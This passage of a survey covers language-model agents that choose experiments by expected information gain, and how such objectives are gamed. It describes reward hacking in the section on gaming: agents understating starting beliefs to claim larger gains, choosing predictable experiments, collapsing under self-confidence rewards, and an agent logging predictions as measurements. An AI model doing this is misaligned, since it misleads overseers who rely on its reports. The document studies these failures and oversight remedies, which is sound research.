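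Across several language models and kinds of target, BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points over direct prompting, and never lowered it. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues, 2026) later reported that a reimplementation of BED-LLM with one 14-billion-parameter model identified fewer animals than the unaided model did. The method depends on how well the underlying model predicts, so a laboratory should test it on its own model.

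An overseer can read nearly everything behind a choice made this way, including the hypotheses, the rejected questions, the predicted answers and the scores. A biologist needs no statistics to notice that the list of hypotheses omits contamination, or that a predicted result is implausible. However, an explanation missing from the list has no effect on the scores, and the list is short. Hartmann and colleagues used 15 hypotheses and 15 candidate questions per turn. Even at this size, the agent needs 225 sets of predicted answers before it asks anything, which is slow and gives the overseer too much to check in full at every turn.

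### Training a model to ask informative questions

Like Deep Adaptive Design, two newer methods move the computation into training. Both use reinforcement learning. The language model produces eight continuations from the same point in a game, each continuation receives a reward, and training makes those with rewards above the group's average more likely. The methods differ mainly in whose beliefs they use to compute the reward.

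ASIG, by Hartmann and colleagues, computes EIG from the beliefs of the model it is training. That model proposes the hypotheses and predicts the answers, as in BED-LLM, and is rewarded with the EIG of each question it asks. A larger, frozen model plays the opponent and answers the questions. A second reward, for winning, gives 5 points for a correct guess and subtracts 1 point for any other question, counted over three turns. The first half of training uses only this second reward, because the model rarely made specific guesses at the start.

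AR-BED, the method in *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, uses a separate, fixed model of the experiment. In the main tests, this was a list of 200 equally likely animals, with GPT-5 estimating the chance of "yes", "no" or "maybe" for each animal and question. Because the list and the set of possible answers are finite, the software can compute the EIG over them exactly. It can therefore reward a question for the information it should reveal on average, rather than the information gained in one particular game. Rewarding the average gave better results in three of the four categories tested. The training also covers the reasoning that the language model writes before it asks a question.

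| | ASIG | AR-BED |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the hypotheses | The model in training | A fixed list |
| Source of the predicted answers | The model in training | GPT-5 |
| Reward for winning the game | Yes | No |
| Output that training shapes | The question | The reasoning and the question |
| Speed in play, relative to BED-LLM | 25 to 36 times as fast | 61 times as fast |

ASIG more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model on animals and plants, neither of which was a training category. It raised the success rate of a 14-billion-parameter model by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants. AR-BED trained on animals alone, yet it solved more games than its untrained base model on animals, plants, celebrities and countries. The results on plants, celebrities and countries are better evidence than those on animals, because the test animals came from the same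 list of 200 that defined the reward. The untrained model solved fewer games in every category when it reasoned before each question. Training without reasoning improved play on animals but made it worse on plants.

In a direct comparison, AR-BED beat BED-LLM and ASIG in most categories, and ASIG came close only on celebrities. The comparison left out ASIG's reward for winning, so it tests the source of the beliefs more than it tests ASIG as designed. Some of AR-BED's advantage may come from GPT-5, which is far stronger than the small model being trained. AR-BED played a game in 39 seconds, while BED-LLM took about 40 minutes, and each training step took ASIG nearly three times as long as AR-BED.

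Both groups then tried MediQ, a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient to help answer a multiple-choice medical question. ASIG's models had no medical training. The smaller one improved from 46.7% to 47.6% correct and committed to fewer wrong answers, while the larger one barely changed. AR-BED's gains were bigger, but its model had first trained on guessing games about diseases, and GPT-5 chose the final diagnosis after five questions. Accuracy rose from 90.5% to 94.7% on 95 dermatology cases and from 84.8% to 90.2% on 92 cases from other specialties. Those gains amount to four and five more correct diagnoses, not much more than the standard errors. So far, there is only weak evidence that skill at guessing games carries over to real investigations.

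AR-BED can also reward information gained over several later questions. In a test built to require planning, a version that looked two steps ahead learned to collect context that was uninformative at first but made later answers useful for identifying a disease. Looking ahead helped less in ordinary Twenty Questions.

Like other amortised policies, both trained models produce a question without scores. AR-BED adds its written reasoning, although that text may not reveal the cause of the choice. Overseers can best inspect AR-BED through its training setup, because they can read and correct the list of hypotheses before training starts. GPT-5 predicts answers only as the model comes up with questions, so people cannot check those predictions in advance, but the software can store them for people to sample later. People can also use the list and GPT-5 to score any question the trained model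 asks. The list needs care, because a version of AR-BED trained only on mammals did badly on other animals. ASIG has no such fixed reference, because the beliefs used to calculate its reward change as the model trains. The model might therefore raise its score by changing its predictions instead of asking better questions.

### Searching a dataset for surprises

*AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a dataset but no research question, unlike Twenty Questions, where someone has already decided what the agent should find out. Language models propose a hypothesis, plan an analysis, write and run the code, and interpret the output. The software then measures how much the result changed the language model's belief in the hypothesis.

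It measures belief by polling. Before the analysis, the software asks the model n times whether the hypothesis is true and counts k₁ "true" answers. It shows the model the result, asks n more times and counts k₂. The two beliefs are

before: Beta(1 + k₁, 1 + n − k₁)

after: Beta(1 + k₁ + k₂, 1 + (n − k₁) + (n − k₂))

Beta(a, b) is a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1. Its mean is a / (a + b), and the distribution gets narrower as a and b grow. The result counts as a surprise if the mean reaches or crosses 0.5.

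Suppose that n is 10 and the model answers "true" eight times before the analysis and once after it. The belief goes from Beta(9, 3) to Beta(10, 12), and its mean falls from 0.75 to 0.45, which counts as a surprise. With three "true" answers afterwards, the mean would be 0.55, which would not count, even though the model would have answered "false" seven times out of ten. The update in effect averages the two sets of answers, so the more the first answers agree, the harder the belief is to overturn. If all ten answers were "true" at first, all ten would have to be "false" afterwards to count as a surprise.

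Repeated answers from one model are not independent observations, so the formula is only loosely Bayesian, and researchers must choose how much weight to give the evidence. Agarwal and colleagues made that weight adjustable in a February 2026 revision. If the second poll counts double, the case with three "true" answers has a mean of 0.47 and becomes a surprise. The revised software also lets the model answer on a five-point scale from "definitely false" to "definitely true" or decline to comment, and it bases the reward on how far the mean shifts instead of only on whether it crosses the threshold.

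The original measure of the shift is closely related to EIG, which is the same distance between the prior and the posterior averaged over possible results. But AutoDiscovery computes it only after an analysis has run, and uses past surprises to decide where to look next. It arranges the hypotheses in a tree, in which each new one follows from the experiments above it on the same branch. The software scores a branch by

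average surprise + C √(2 ln N_parent / N)

where N is the number of visits to the branch, N_parent is the number of visits to the point where it splits off, and C sets the weight on exploration. Take a split with 24 visits and C set to 1. A branch with 6 surprises in 20 visits scores 0.86, while one with 1 surprise in 4 visits scores 1.51. The search goes to the second, whose record is slightly worse but much shorter.

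With GPT-4o, this search found 5% to 29% more surprises than the alternatives using the same model, across 21 datasets with 500 hypotheses each. With the reasoning model o4-mini, it did no better than a search that always expanded the best branch so far.

The human study gives a stronger reason to measure changes in belief. People with advanced degrees in technical fields found 67% of AutoDiscovery's surprises surprising too. The figure was 11% when the search rewarded hypotheses that the language model called surprising, 15% when it rewarded those the model called interesting, and 21% when it rewarded those the model called useful. But people rated the hypotheses from all four searches about equally interesting and useful, so finding more surprises did not mean finding better questions. The raters came from an online panel and spent roughly a minute on each hypothesis, which makes them a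 poor substitute for specialists.

Agarwal and colleagues also checked 175 experiments by hand. They judged 98.0% to be faithfully implemented and 98.6% to be valid, meaning that the data could support the experiment and the experiment helped to test the hypothesis. All 175 came from one dataset on body mass index, and the annotators co-wrote the paper. A valid test can still produce a false positive. If none of 500 hypotheses were true, tests at the usual 5% threshold would confirm about 25 of them.

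For each hypothesis, an overseer can see the polls, the code, the output and the experiments that led to it, but not a forecast for the next experiment, because the software has only the branch's past record to use. The revised version ran 500 experiments in about eight hours, close to one a minute, so a reviewer could read only a sample of them.

### Giving the agent a statistical optimiser

Language models can read a description of a problem but are often badly calibrated, meaning their stated probabilities don't match how often things happen. Statistical optimisers have roughly the opposite strengths. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues, 2026) combines a language-model agent, Sara, with an optimisation program, lenz, which fits a Gaussian process to the recorded results. Sara can request a proposal from lenz, get predictions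 about its own ideas, check how well the Gaussian process predicts results left out of the fit, narrow the search or change the acquisition function. Sara then accepts, adjusts or overrides the proposal and commits to an experiment.

Brunzema and colleagues tested this on four simulated chemical reactions, each with a plain-language description. The table gives the range of median shortfalls from the best possible yield across the reactions.

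| Method | Who chooses the next experiment | Shortfall (yield points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sara with Claude Opus 4.8 | A language model that can consult a surrogate model | 0.3 to 1.8 |
| Ax | A standard Bayesian optimiser | 1.3 to 7.4 |
| LLAMBO | A language model working from a table of past results | 24.6 to 38.8 |

LLAMBO started well because the description pointed it to sensible conditions, but it stalled far below the optimum. Ax got close to the optimum but took longer to find the productive region. Sara performed about as well as Ax on standard mathematical test functions without any description.

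Brunzema and colleagues measured what the surrogate model contributes by hiding it and leaving Sara with ordinary programming tools. The language model sometimes recognised the standard functions from the results, even though the researchers had renamed the settings and moved the optimum, so they also used random functions that it could not have seen in training. The surrogate model gave a clear advantage when there were 12 or 16 settings to choose. Anyone evaluating such an agent needs problems that it cannot have seen before, because success on a familiar benchmark may come from memory.

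Sara can also change its objectives partway through a study. In one simulated study, it began by minimising a model's prediction error within a limit on computing power. It was then instructed to find the whole trade-off between error and computing power. Sara made computing power a second objective, revised the other limits, switched acquisition functions and kept all the earlier results. An amortised policy would generally need retraining after such a change. This was a single demonstration, but it suggests that an agent is easier to steer if it keeps its data separate from its goals.

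The arrangement also leaves good records. The program keeps one log of experiments and another of events, and Sara's instructions require it to state, before each experiment, what it believes and what it expects to learn. A reviewer with little time could start with the cases where Sara overrode the optimiser.

However, the records are reliable only if the agent enters accurate data. In early trials, Sara occasionally recorded predictions as measurements. Forbidding this in its instructions worked, but a laboratory shouldn't have to depend on that instruction. If only the instruments can write to the results log, the agent cannot make that mistake.

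### Whether the agents respond to evidence

An agent that picks good experiments may be learning from its results or relying on what it learned in training. The difference matters most where that prior knowledge is wrong. *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (Gupta, Hartford and Liu, 2025) examined this question. According to *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, the study found that language models were insensitive to experimental feedback, which suggests that they relied more on prior knowledge than on new evidence.

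Agarwal and colleagues found the opposite fault, a model giving new evidence too much weight. GPT-4o's belief that health strongly predicts lifespan had a mean of 0.96. After they showed the model 25 facts in favour and 25 against, the mean dropped to 0.51, as if the model had known nothing beforehand. If the facts on each side are equally strong, Bayes' rule would leave the belief where it was. AutoDiscovery's averaging gave 0.74, which is closer to the original 0.96. Because a language model may give new evidence too little weight in one setting and too much in another, there is good reason to have separate software keep track of the evidence.

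*Experimental Experience Modeling for Autonomous Research* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores the original record of each experiment with a written lesson, including the conditions under which the finding applies. Before a new experiment, the agent judges whether its stored lessons are enough to decide whether to pursue, revise or reject the idea. If they aren't, it runs a small pilot to get the missing information. On 25 machine-learning research topics, the agent scored 0.674 overall, against 0.596 for the strongest rival, and used 11.4% fewer tokens, the units of text that a language model processes. A language model assigned the scores, so the difference in quality is less certain than the reduction in tokens.

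Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that most language-model agents do not investigate at all. A deployed model is a fixed function from its input to a distribution over the next piece of text. Varying the randomness, searching over many drafts or retrieving documents changes the input or the sampling, but does not improve the agent's predictions about the world. They would call an agent curious only if it meets four conditions:

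- It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
- It improves those predictions using current results.
- It chooses actions for the improvement it expects.
- It keeps the improvement after its working text has been cleared.

An open-ended agent would also have to choose its own questions.

One objection is that a language model's predictions do improve as results accumulate in its input. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may meet the first two conditions, but reply that the improvement does not determine the model's next action and disappears when the text is removed. Their reply is persuasive for a model working alone but applies less to one inside a larger system. They count AutoDiscovery among the systems whose next action depends on what it is expected to reveal. BED-LLM's scoring step and Sara's surrogate model seem to qualify on the same grounds, so an overseer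 should judge the whole system, including the software around the language model.

They also suggest tests that an overseer could run without looking inside the model. In one, the overseer gives results to one copy of the agent but not to another, and checks whether the first copy then predicts new outcomes better. In another, the overseer offers the agent experiments that are equally useful for the task and checks whether it prefers the more informative ones. That preference should disappear when the overseer switches off the signal that rewards information.

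Choosing experiments well also requires judging which ideas are worth testing. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark tests this with 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, each labeled with the proposal that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers would agree with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model tested matched them 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sorting a backlog of untested hypotheses is a similar task, so a laboratory should be cautious about letting a model decide which projects to drop.

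## How an information-gain objective can be gamed

An agent that maximises expected information gain can score well without teaching its overseer anything useful. The score may count noise as knowledge, include information that nobody needs, or rely on the agent's own reports of what it believes. It also leaves out the resources needed to obtain the information. These problems can arise without any intent to deceive, because training strengthens whatever raises the reward, and a search over candidates favours those whose scores are overestimated.

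| Failure | Status |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps returning to random outcomes | Observed in trained agents |
| The agent gathers information that doesn't help with the task | Observed in trained models |
| The agent understates its starting belief and so claims a larger gain | Derived |
| Rewards for a model's own confidence or predictions ruin its performance | Observed in trained language models |
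| The agent feeds itself false observations | Argued for idealised agents |
| Exploration eventually causes any harm that stays possible | Proved for idealised agents |

### Noise that looks like something to learn

Much of the evidence about noise comes from agents trained by reinforcement learning. When a task rarely gives a reward, as in a maze with a reward only at the exit, developers often add a curiosity bonus. A simple bonus is the agent's error in predicting what it will observe next. The agent can collect this bonus forever by watching television static, because every frame is unpredictable. Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, describe this noisy-TV problem both for noise already present in the surroundings and for noise the agent triggers itself, for instance by pressing a button on a remote control. In a laboratory, the noise might come from a sensor with a loose cable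 or from a mixing step that varies each time.

An agent that maximizes exact EIG isn't drawn to pure noise, because noise has an EIG of zero, like the chemist's uninformative test. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) proves that bonuses based on information gain shrink to zero as the agent becomes certain how its environment behaves. Bonuses based on prediction error may never shrink, so they can keep distracting the agent from its task.

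Real agents mostly use approximations of information gain, which can overrate noisy experiments even though the exact calculation does not. Suppose a Gaussian process predicts an enzyme's heat tolerance with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the measurement noise for that enzyme is 4 °C. One measurement is then expected to provide 0.04 bits of information. A model that assumes noise of 1 °C for every enzyme would give a value of 0.5 bits, more than ten times too high. Another common approximation trains several models on the same data and scores a design by how much their predictions disagree. With few data, the models disagree partly because each has fitted the noise differently, so noisy designs look informative until the agent has measured them many times.

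Hou and colleagues instead reward learning progress. One neural network predicts the next observation, and a second predicts how large the first network's error would have been before its latest update. The reward is

reward = expected error before the update − error after the update

where each error is the logarithm of the mean squared difference between prediction and observation. For static, both errors are large and about equal, so the reward is close to zero. For something learnable, the error falls and the reward is positive. The second network is necessary because a single old model might happen to have predicted a particular observation well, which would make the reward negative even though the agent had learned something.

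The paper proves that if the noise is Gaussian and of constant size, this reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained. With one further condition, the reward is zero only when the information gain is zero. However, a lower bound does not guarantee that the action with the larger reward is the more informative one.

One test used a simulated car in a valley and divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells. In the noisy version, an extra action froze the car and returned random observations. The table gives the share of cells visited, averaged over five runs.

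| Source of the bonus | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning progress | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |
| Disagreement among several models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Prediction error, counting only features the agent can control | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |

Noise hurt learning progress the least, but without noise it explored less than disagreement did. Its lead in the noisy version was also smaller than the variation between its own runs, so the test is stronger evidence of robustness than of better exploration. A three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit gave similar results. Learning progress reached the most places when one wall showed flickering pixels (1,434) and when idling triggered random images (1,340), while another method reached the most without noise (1,276).

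These agents learned over far more steps than a laboratory has experiments. Learning progress can also be measured only after a result arrives, so it cannot replace a forecast such as EIG. An overseer can still use learning progress as a check. If an agent keeps requesting the same kind of experiment and its predictions for that kind are not improving, it is probably requesting them because their results are noisy. Repeating a few designs early in a campaign would also give the surrogate model a direct measurement of the noise.

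### Information about the wrong thing

An agent can separate knowledge from noise perfectly and still learn the wrong things. BALD can lead to this because it counts information about every parameter, needed or not. Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) prove in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* that the BALD score can grow without limit while the useful information falls to zero.

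The paper's example uses a Gaussian process on a line, with predictions needed only between 0 and 1. The correlation between the values at two points is e^(−distance²), and the noise variance equals the prior variance. The agent measures at M, 2M, 3M and so on up to M², so with M = 10 it measures at 10, 20 and so on up to 100. The values at these points are almost uncorrelated, so each measurement adds about half a bit to the BALD score, for a total of 5 bits. But the nearest point is 9 units from the interval, where the correlation is about 10⁻³⁵, so the agent learns essentially nothing about the values people need. A single measurement at 0.5 has a BALD score of only half a bit, yet it gives between 0.26 and 0.5 bits about the value at every point in the interval.

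The same thing happened in trained models. In one test, the agent could request labels for up to 50 examples from an unlabelled pool of 100,000. BALD selected inputs at the extreme edges, and over 100 repetitions, models trained on its selections made far less accurate predictions than models trained on randomly chosen examples. Accuracy also fell as the pool grew, even though the additional inputs came from the same distribution, because a larger pool contains more unusual inputs. A laboratory that gives its agent a longer list of candidate experiments may therefore get worse choices.

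Bickford Smith and colleagues' remedy is the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), which changes the target quantity from the parameters to the predictions:

EPIG(x) = E_x* { H[y* | x*] − E_y H[y* | x*, x, y] }

Here x* is an input drawn at random from the cases that people want to predict, and y* is its label. A candidate x is scored by how much the agent expects learning its label y to reduce its uncertainty about y*, averaged over those cases. A strange input therefore scores well only if its label would help the agent predict the labels of ordinary inputs.

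EPIG matched or beat BALD on three standard datasets with two kinds of model. Its advantage was largest in a test of telling handwritten 1s from 7s, where the pool contained equal numbers of all ten digits, so eight in ten candidates were irrelevant. People cannot always filter out irrelevant candidates beforehand, since they may not know which ones are relevant until they have a trained model. *Making Better Use of Unlabelled Data in Bayesian Active Learning*, a 2024 follow-up, found that EPIG clearly beat random choice in cases where BALD did not. On handwritten digits, BALD lost its clear advantage over random choice when the researchers swapped the network that encoded the images.

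EPIG takes more computation for classification because the software repeats the calculation for each sampled target case. It also needs someone to supply those cases, which helps with oversight. A biochemist might not know which parameters of a neural network matter, but could easily list the enzymes whose behaviour the laboratory needs to predict, and could edit the list to change the agent's priorities. If the list omits a kind of enzyme, EPIG assigns no value to learning about it unless that knowledge also helps predict the listed enzymes. If nobody can supply a list, the agent can use the pool instead, and EPIG still performed well that way in all three tests with digits.

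### Beliefs that the agent reports about itself

In both of those failures, the agent's stated beliefs are its real ones. But a language model that states its own beliefs and earns a reward for information gain can raise the reward by misreporting them. Suppose an agent studying the failing catalyst is 90% sure that an impurity is to blame. Its real uncertainty is 0.47 bits, but it reports even odds, which is 1 bit. After running a test, it honestly reports that it is 98% sure, which leaves 0.14 bits. The agent has claimed a gain of 0.86 bits when the real gain was 0.33.

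A partial remedy is to reward the change in the probability that the agent gives to the true answer. Let p₀ be that probability at the start and pₜ the probability after t experiments. The reward for each experiment is

rₜ = log₂ pₜ − log₂ pₜ₋₁

Over T experiments, the rewards add up to

(log₂ p₁ − log₂ p₀) + (log₂ p₂ − log₂ p₁) + … + (log₂ p_T − log₂ p_T₋₁) = log₂ p_T − log₂ p₀

The total depends only on the first and last reports, because every intermediate report appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Misreporting along the way therefore gains nothing overall. If the impurity is to blame, an agent that honestly starts at 90% and ends at 98% earns 0.12 bits, while one that pretends to start at 50% earns 0.97. The overseer can prevent this by fixing the starting belief, for example at 50%. Both agents then earn 0.97 bits, and they can earn more only by giving a better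 final answer.

Exaggerating confidence in the final answer also lowers the agent's average score. An agent that is 98% sure and reports 98% has an average final score, log₂ p_T, of −0.14. If it reports 99.9%, the average falls to −0.20, because the rare mistakes are penalized more heavily. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) distinguishes rewards that merely give no reason to misreport confidence from rewards that also give more for confident correct answers and less for confident wrong ones. A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence, belongs only to the weaker class. The log score belongs to the stronger class, because it rises with confidence in a correct answer and falls with confidence in a wrong one.

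The remedy is partial because the software needs the true answer to look up its probability. That answer is available in guessing games and in investigations that people have already solved, but not in a live investigation. Without the answer, a fixed starting belief makes matters worse. The claimed gain becomes a constant minus the agent's final uncertainty, so the agent scores highest by declaring itself certain, whether it is right or wrong.

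### When confidence becomes the reward

Researchers have tried rewarding language models for certainty alone, mostly in mathematics. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) proposes a reward that rises as the model becomes more certain about each next token and can be computed without knowing the correct answers. This can work because a model's confident answers are often correct. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), such rewards are informative only if the model already gives good solutions a useful share of its probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the problems at hand.

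*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested five unsupervised rewards on a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Rewarding the model for agreeing with the majority of its own answers at first improved accuracy about as much as training on correct answers did, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Nearly every setting tested eventually led to decline, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 training steps.

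The mathematics explains why. With the majority reward, a full update multiplies the odds of the majority answer:

new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. If β is 1, an answer with 60% of the votes would rise to 80% after one full update and 92% after two. Real training steps go only part of the way, but in the same direction, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is correct. He and colleagues also trained the model on 25 single problems, using a different confidence reward. In 22 cases training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong, and in three it changed whether the answer was correct.

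The model's shortcut depended on the reward. Its answers became very short when the reward was the probability of the whole answer, which is a product over its tokens, and it padded them with repetition when the reward was the average certainty per token. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models trained on majority agreement kept their reasoning largely intact but put the same kind of wrong, self-consistent answer in the final answer box. An overseer who read only the reasoning could easily miss that. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) points out that giving the same answer to every question maximizes this kind of reward.

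In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), researchers removed only the training examples in which the majority answer was wrong, and training became stable. So the collapse came from the model reinforcing its own errors.

Researchers disagree over whether careful training can avoid the problem. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) found that maximising certainty directly led to collapse, but reported stable training when certainty only determined how much weight each answer received relative to the others. Of the five measures He et al. studied, this measure of certainty was one of the two that declined most slowly, so a run that stops early could look stable. They recommend rewards from outside the model, such as those based on running a program or checking a proof, but found that training on very small datasets can also avoid collapse.

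### Predictable rooms and broken sums

A laboratory can check an agent's predictions against experimental results, but an agent that chooses its own experiments can also do well on this check by choosing ones whose results are easy to predict. Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed this in language-model agents that carry out multi-step tasks. Before each step, the agent predicted features of its next observation, and a fixed rule compared the predictions with the actual observation. The agent earned a small reward for each improvement in accuracy from one step to the next.

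This reward also telescopes, so over a whole task it could add at most 0.1, compared with 10 for success. Yet all eleven runs that kept this reward with the standard training settings and no safeguards collapsed. In the simulated household tasks, prediction accuracy approached 100% while task success approached zero. Wang calls this the dark room, after an old puzzle about why a creature that wants to avoid surprise doesn't sit in the dark. It is the reverse of the noisy-TV problem, in which agents seek out whatever they cannot predict.

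The small reward became powerful because the training method, GRPO, subtracts the average reward of a group of attempts and divides by the group's spread. When every attempt fails, the main differences left are in the prediction reward, and dividing by the spread enlarges them to full size. Cutting the weight of the prediction reward from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore did not help. When Wang removed only the division, performance returned to the level of training without the prediction reward. The study shows that bounding the total reward does not protect against gaming if training rescales the individual steps. It used models with up to 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

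Total reward can also exceed the net information gained if losses are clipped to zero. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber et al., 2026) trained models on Twenty Questions, rewarding increases in the log probability of the true answer but counting decreases as zero. If that probability goes from 50% to 90%, back to 50% and up to 90% again, the agent earns 1.70 bits instead of the 0.85 it would earn without clipping. An agent could in principle increase its reward by repeatedly losing and regaining confidence in the right answer.

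Clipping gave the best training of the variants compared. With this method, the 4-billion-parameter model found the secret word in 33.7% of games, against 24.4% when training rewarded mainly the outcome. But training collapsed when the belief reward had a weight of 0.5 or more, and it worked best at 0.1.

Rewarding only the final answer can fail to teach an agent to look for information at all, though it would be simpler than rewarding information gain. According to *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026), an agent that is poor at updating its beliefs gets little benefit from asking a good question, so training does little to reinforce it. When the researchers kept the questions the same but gave the answers to a better belief-updater, informative questions were much more strongly linked to reward.

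That is a good reason to keep the beliefs outside the agent. *CIGPO* (2026) uses the same change in log probability but takes the probabilities from a frozen copy of the model, so the model in training can't raise its reward by altering the beliefs that determine it. AR-BED's fixed list of hypotheses gives similar protection, but ASIG has none. AutoDiscovery would be exposed to misreporting if developers trained the language model it polls on the surprises that model reported.

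In a live investigation, where the true answer is unknown, an overseer could set aside some experiments and test the agent on their outcomes. The agent would predict these outcomes before and after its own campaign, and the overseer would use the log score to measure the improvement. The overseer has to choose the test experiments, since the agent could pick ones that were easy to predict, and has to keep the results from the agent until it has made its final predictions. The laboratory then has fewer experiments left for discovery.

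### Information at any price

Even with honest beliefs, a suitable target and no confusion about noise, EIG gives weight only to information. Theorists have studied idealised agents with this goal. *AIXIjs* (2017) explains that Laurent Orseau proposed knowledge-seeking agents in 2011 partly to avoid arbitrary rewards, because knowledge is an objective quantity once someone has chosen the possible models and the prior.

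These agents come in two main versions. An entropy-seeking agent looks for observations it considers improbable, while an information-seeking agent maximises its expected information gain. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) reports that both eventually learn to act optimally in any computable environment without randomness. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that when there is randomness, noise distracts the entropy-seeking agent, which is the noisy-TV problem again.

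Knowledge-seeking has one apparent safety advantage. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) sets out Ring and Orseau's argument about a delusion box, an imagined device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations. An agent that wants reward can use the box to show itself the maximum reward of 1 forever. Let P be the agent's probability that the box works, and let r, which is below 1, be the average reward it expects from leaving a working box unused. Using the box is worth at least P, and not using it is worth at most rP + (1 − P). If r is 0.8, the agent should use the box once P exceeds 0.83, and exploring can raise P as close to 1 as necessary.

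A knowledge-seeking agent has less reason to use the box, because it would learn nothing from observations it had written itself. According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), this protection requires that the box cannot produce truly random observations and that the agent cannot predict the outside world, so it may disappear once the agent has learned everything it can about the world. Ring and Orseau's arguments are not complete proofs, and they concern idealised agents, so an overseer shouldn't treat curiosity as a safeguard against tampering with instruments.

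A stronger result, about harm, comes from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020), which considers agents that are guaranteed to learn to act optimally. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment, the value of its behaviour approaches the best value possible from its current position. Value is expected future reward, weighted by time and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. An agent that has fallen into a trap still satisfies the guarantee if it does as well as the trap allows.

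The theorem makes one assumption about the real environment, that no course of action brings the agent's value close to 1 and keeps it there. Under that assumption, any event, such as the destruction of the agent or a fire in the laboratory, will with probability 1 either happen or become inaccessible. An event stays accessible if the agent keeps encountering some recognisable situation in which a fixed course of action, over a fixed number of steps, would cause the event with at least some fixed probability ε.

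The proof starts by showing that such an agent tries every course of action infinitely often. Suppose it has tried one n times and will never try it again. There is another computable environment that has behaved identically so far but would give maximum reward forever after one more try. The agent's experience cannot rule this environment out, and the guarantee covers it too, so the agent has to try again. The same argument applies after every further try. Without the assumption, an agent already receiving nearly the maximum reward would have nothing to gain from another try.

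If each try causes the event with probability at least ε, the chance of avoiding it through n tries is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which goes to zero as n grows. With ε at 1%, that chance is below 1% after 500 tries.

The theorem covers agents that explore to gain information. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) introduces one such agent, Inq, which explores more often when it expects to learn more. A slightly weaker version of the theorem covers agents whose performance is optimal only on average over time.

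An agent without the guarantee can stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues describe a Bayesian agent with a safe action that always gives a reward of 0.5 and a risky action that gives 0 until some unknown time, then 1 forever. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the risky action will never give a reward. Trying it once at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.59, so it should explore. If it tries the risky action at step 100 and gets nothing, that belief rises to about 99%, and another try is no longer worth the reward it would lose. An agent that uses EVSI has a similar reason to stop.

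The theorem rules out an agent that a laboratory might want, one that is certain to find the best option in any computable environment and also never causes a harm that remains possible. It does not predict accidents in any particular laboratory, because it assumes unlimited time and a guarantee covering every computable environment, while SAMPLE chose from 1,352 enzymes for 20 rounds. Trained agents have crossed boundaries in practice, but those incidents don't test a result about infinite exploration.

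An overseer can use the theorem's other branch. Cohen and colleagues call an agent incapacitated if it can no longer reach its own destruction, because for a capable agent in the real world this would usually mean a large loss of ability. But people want a laboratory agent to be unable to start a fire. Permanently removing the means to cause a harm satisfies the theorem without the harm occurring, although the laboratory also loses any discovery that depended on those means.

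Their remedy is an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. When it expects to gain enough information, it is likely to let a mentor, who may be a person, choose the action. Otherwise, it takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. In the long run, Mentee does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but people must be able to trust the mentor not to cause the harm they are worried about.

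Letting the agent explore while the mentor vetoes dangerous actions would interfere less, and Cohen and colleagues prefer this approach where the mentor can recognise danger. They doubt that a mentor always can in complex environments. A person might never carry out a dangerous sequence of steps simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, yet fail to see the danger when an agent proposes it. For unfamiliar experiments, it may therefore be safer for a chemist to choose the design than to approve the agent's choice, though this limits exploration to what the chemist would think of trying.

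## When the agent's uncertainty is wrong

An agent that never misreports its beliefs can still be wrong about how much it knows. In the chemist's example, the agent assumes the impurity test identifies the cause of the catalyst's failure correctly 90% of the time, so from even odds it expects to gain 0.53 bits. If the test is right only 60% of the time, perhaps because a reagent has aged, the true EIG is 0.03 bits. After a positive result, the agent would then state 90% confidence in the impurity when it should state 60%.

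Suppose an agent is 50% confident in a hypothesis and believes a test of it is right 90% of the time, when the test is really right only 60% of the time. The agent will choose this test over one that it correctly believes is right 75% of the time, even though the second test has an expected information gain (EIG) of 0.19 bits and the first provides about a sixth as much. If the agent then repeats the first test and gets three positive results in a row, it will be 99.9% confident in the hypothesis when it should be 77% confident.

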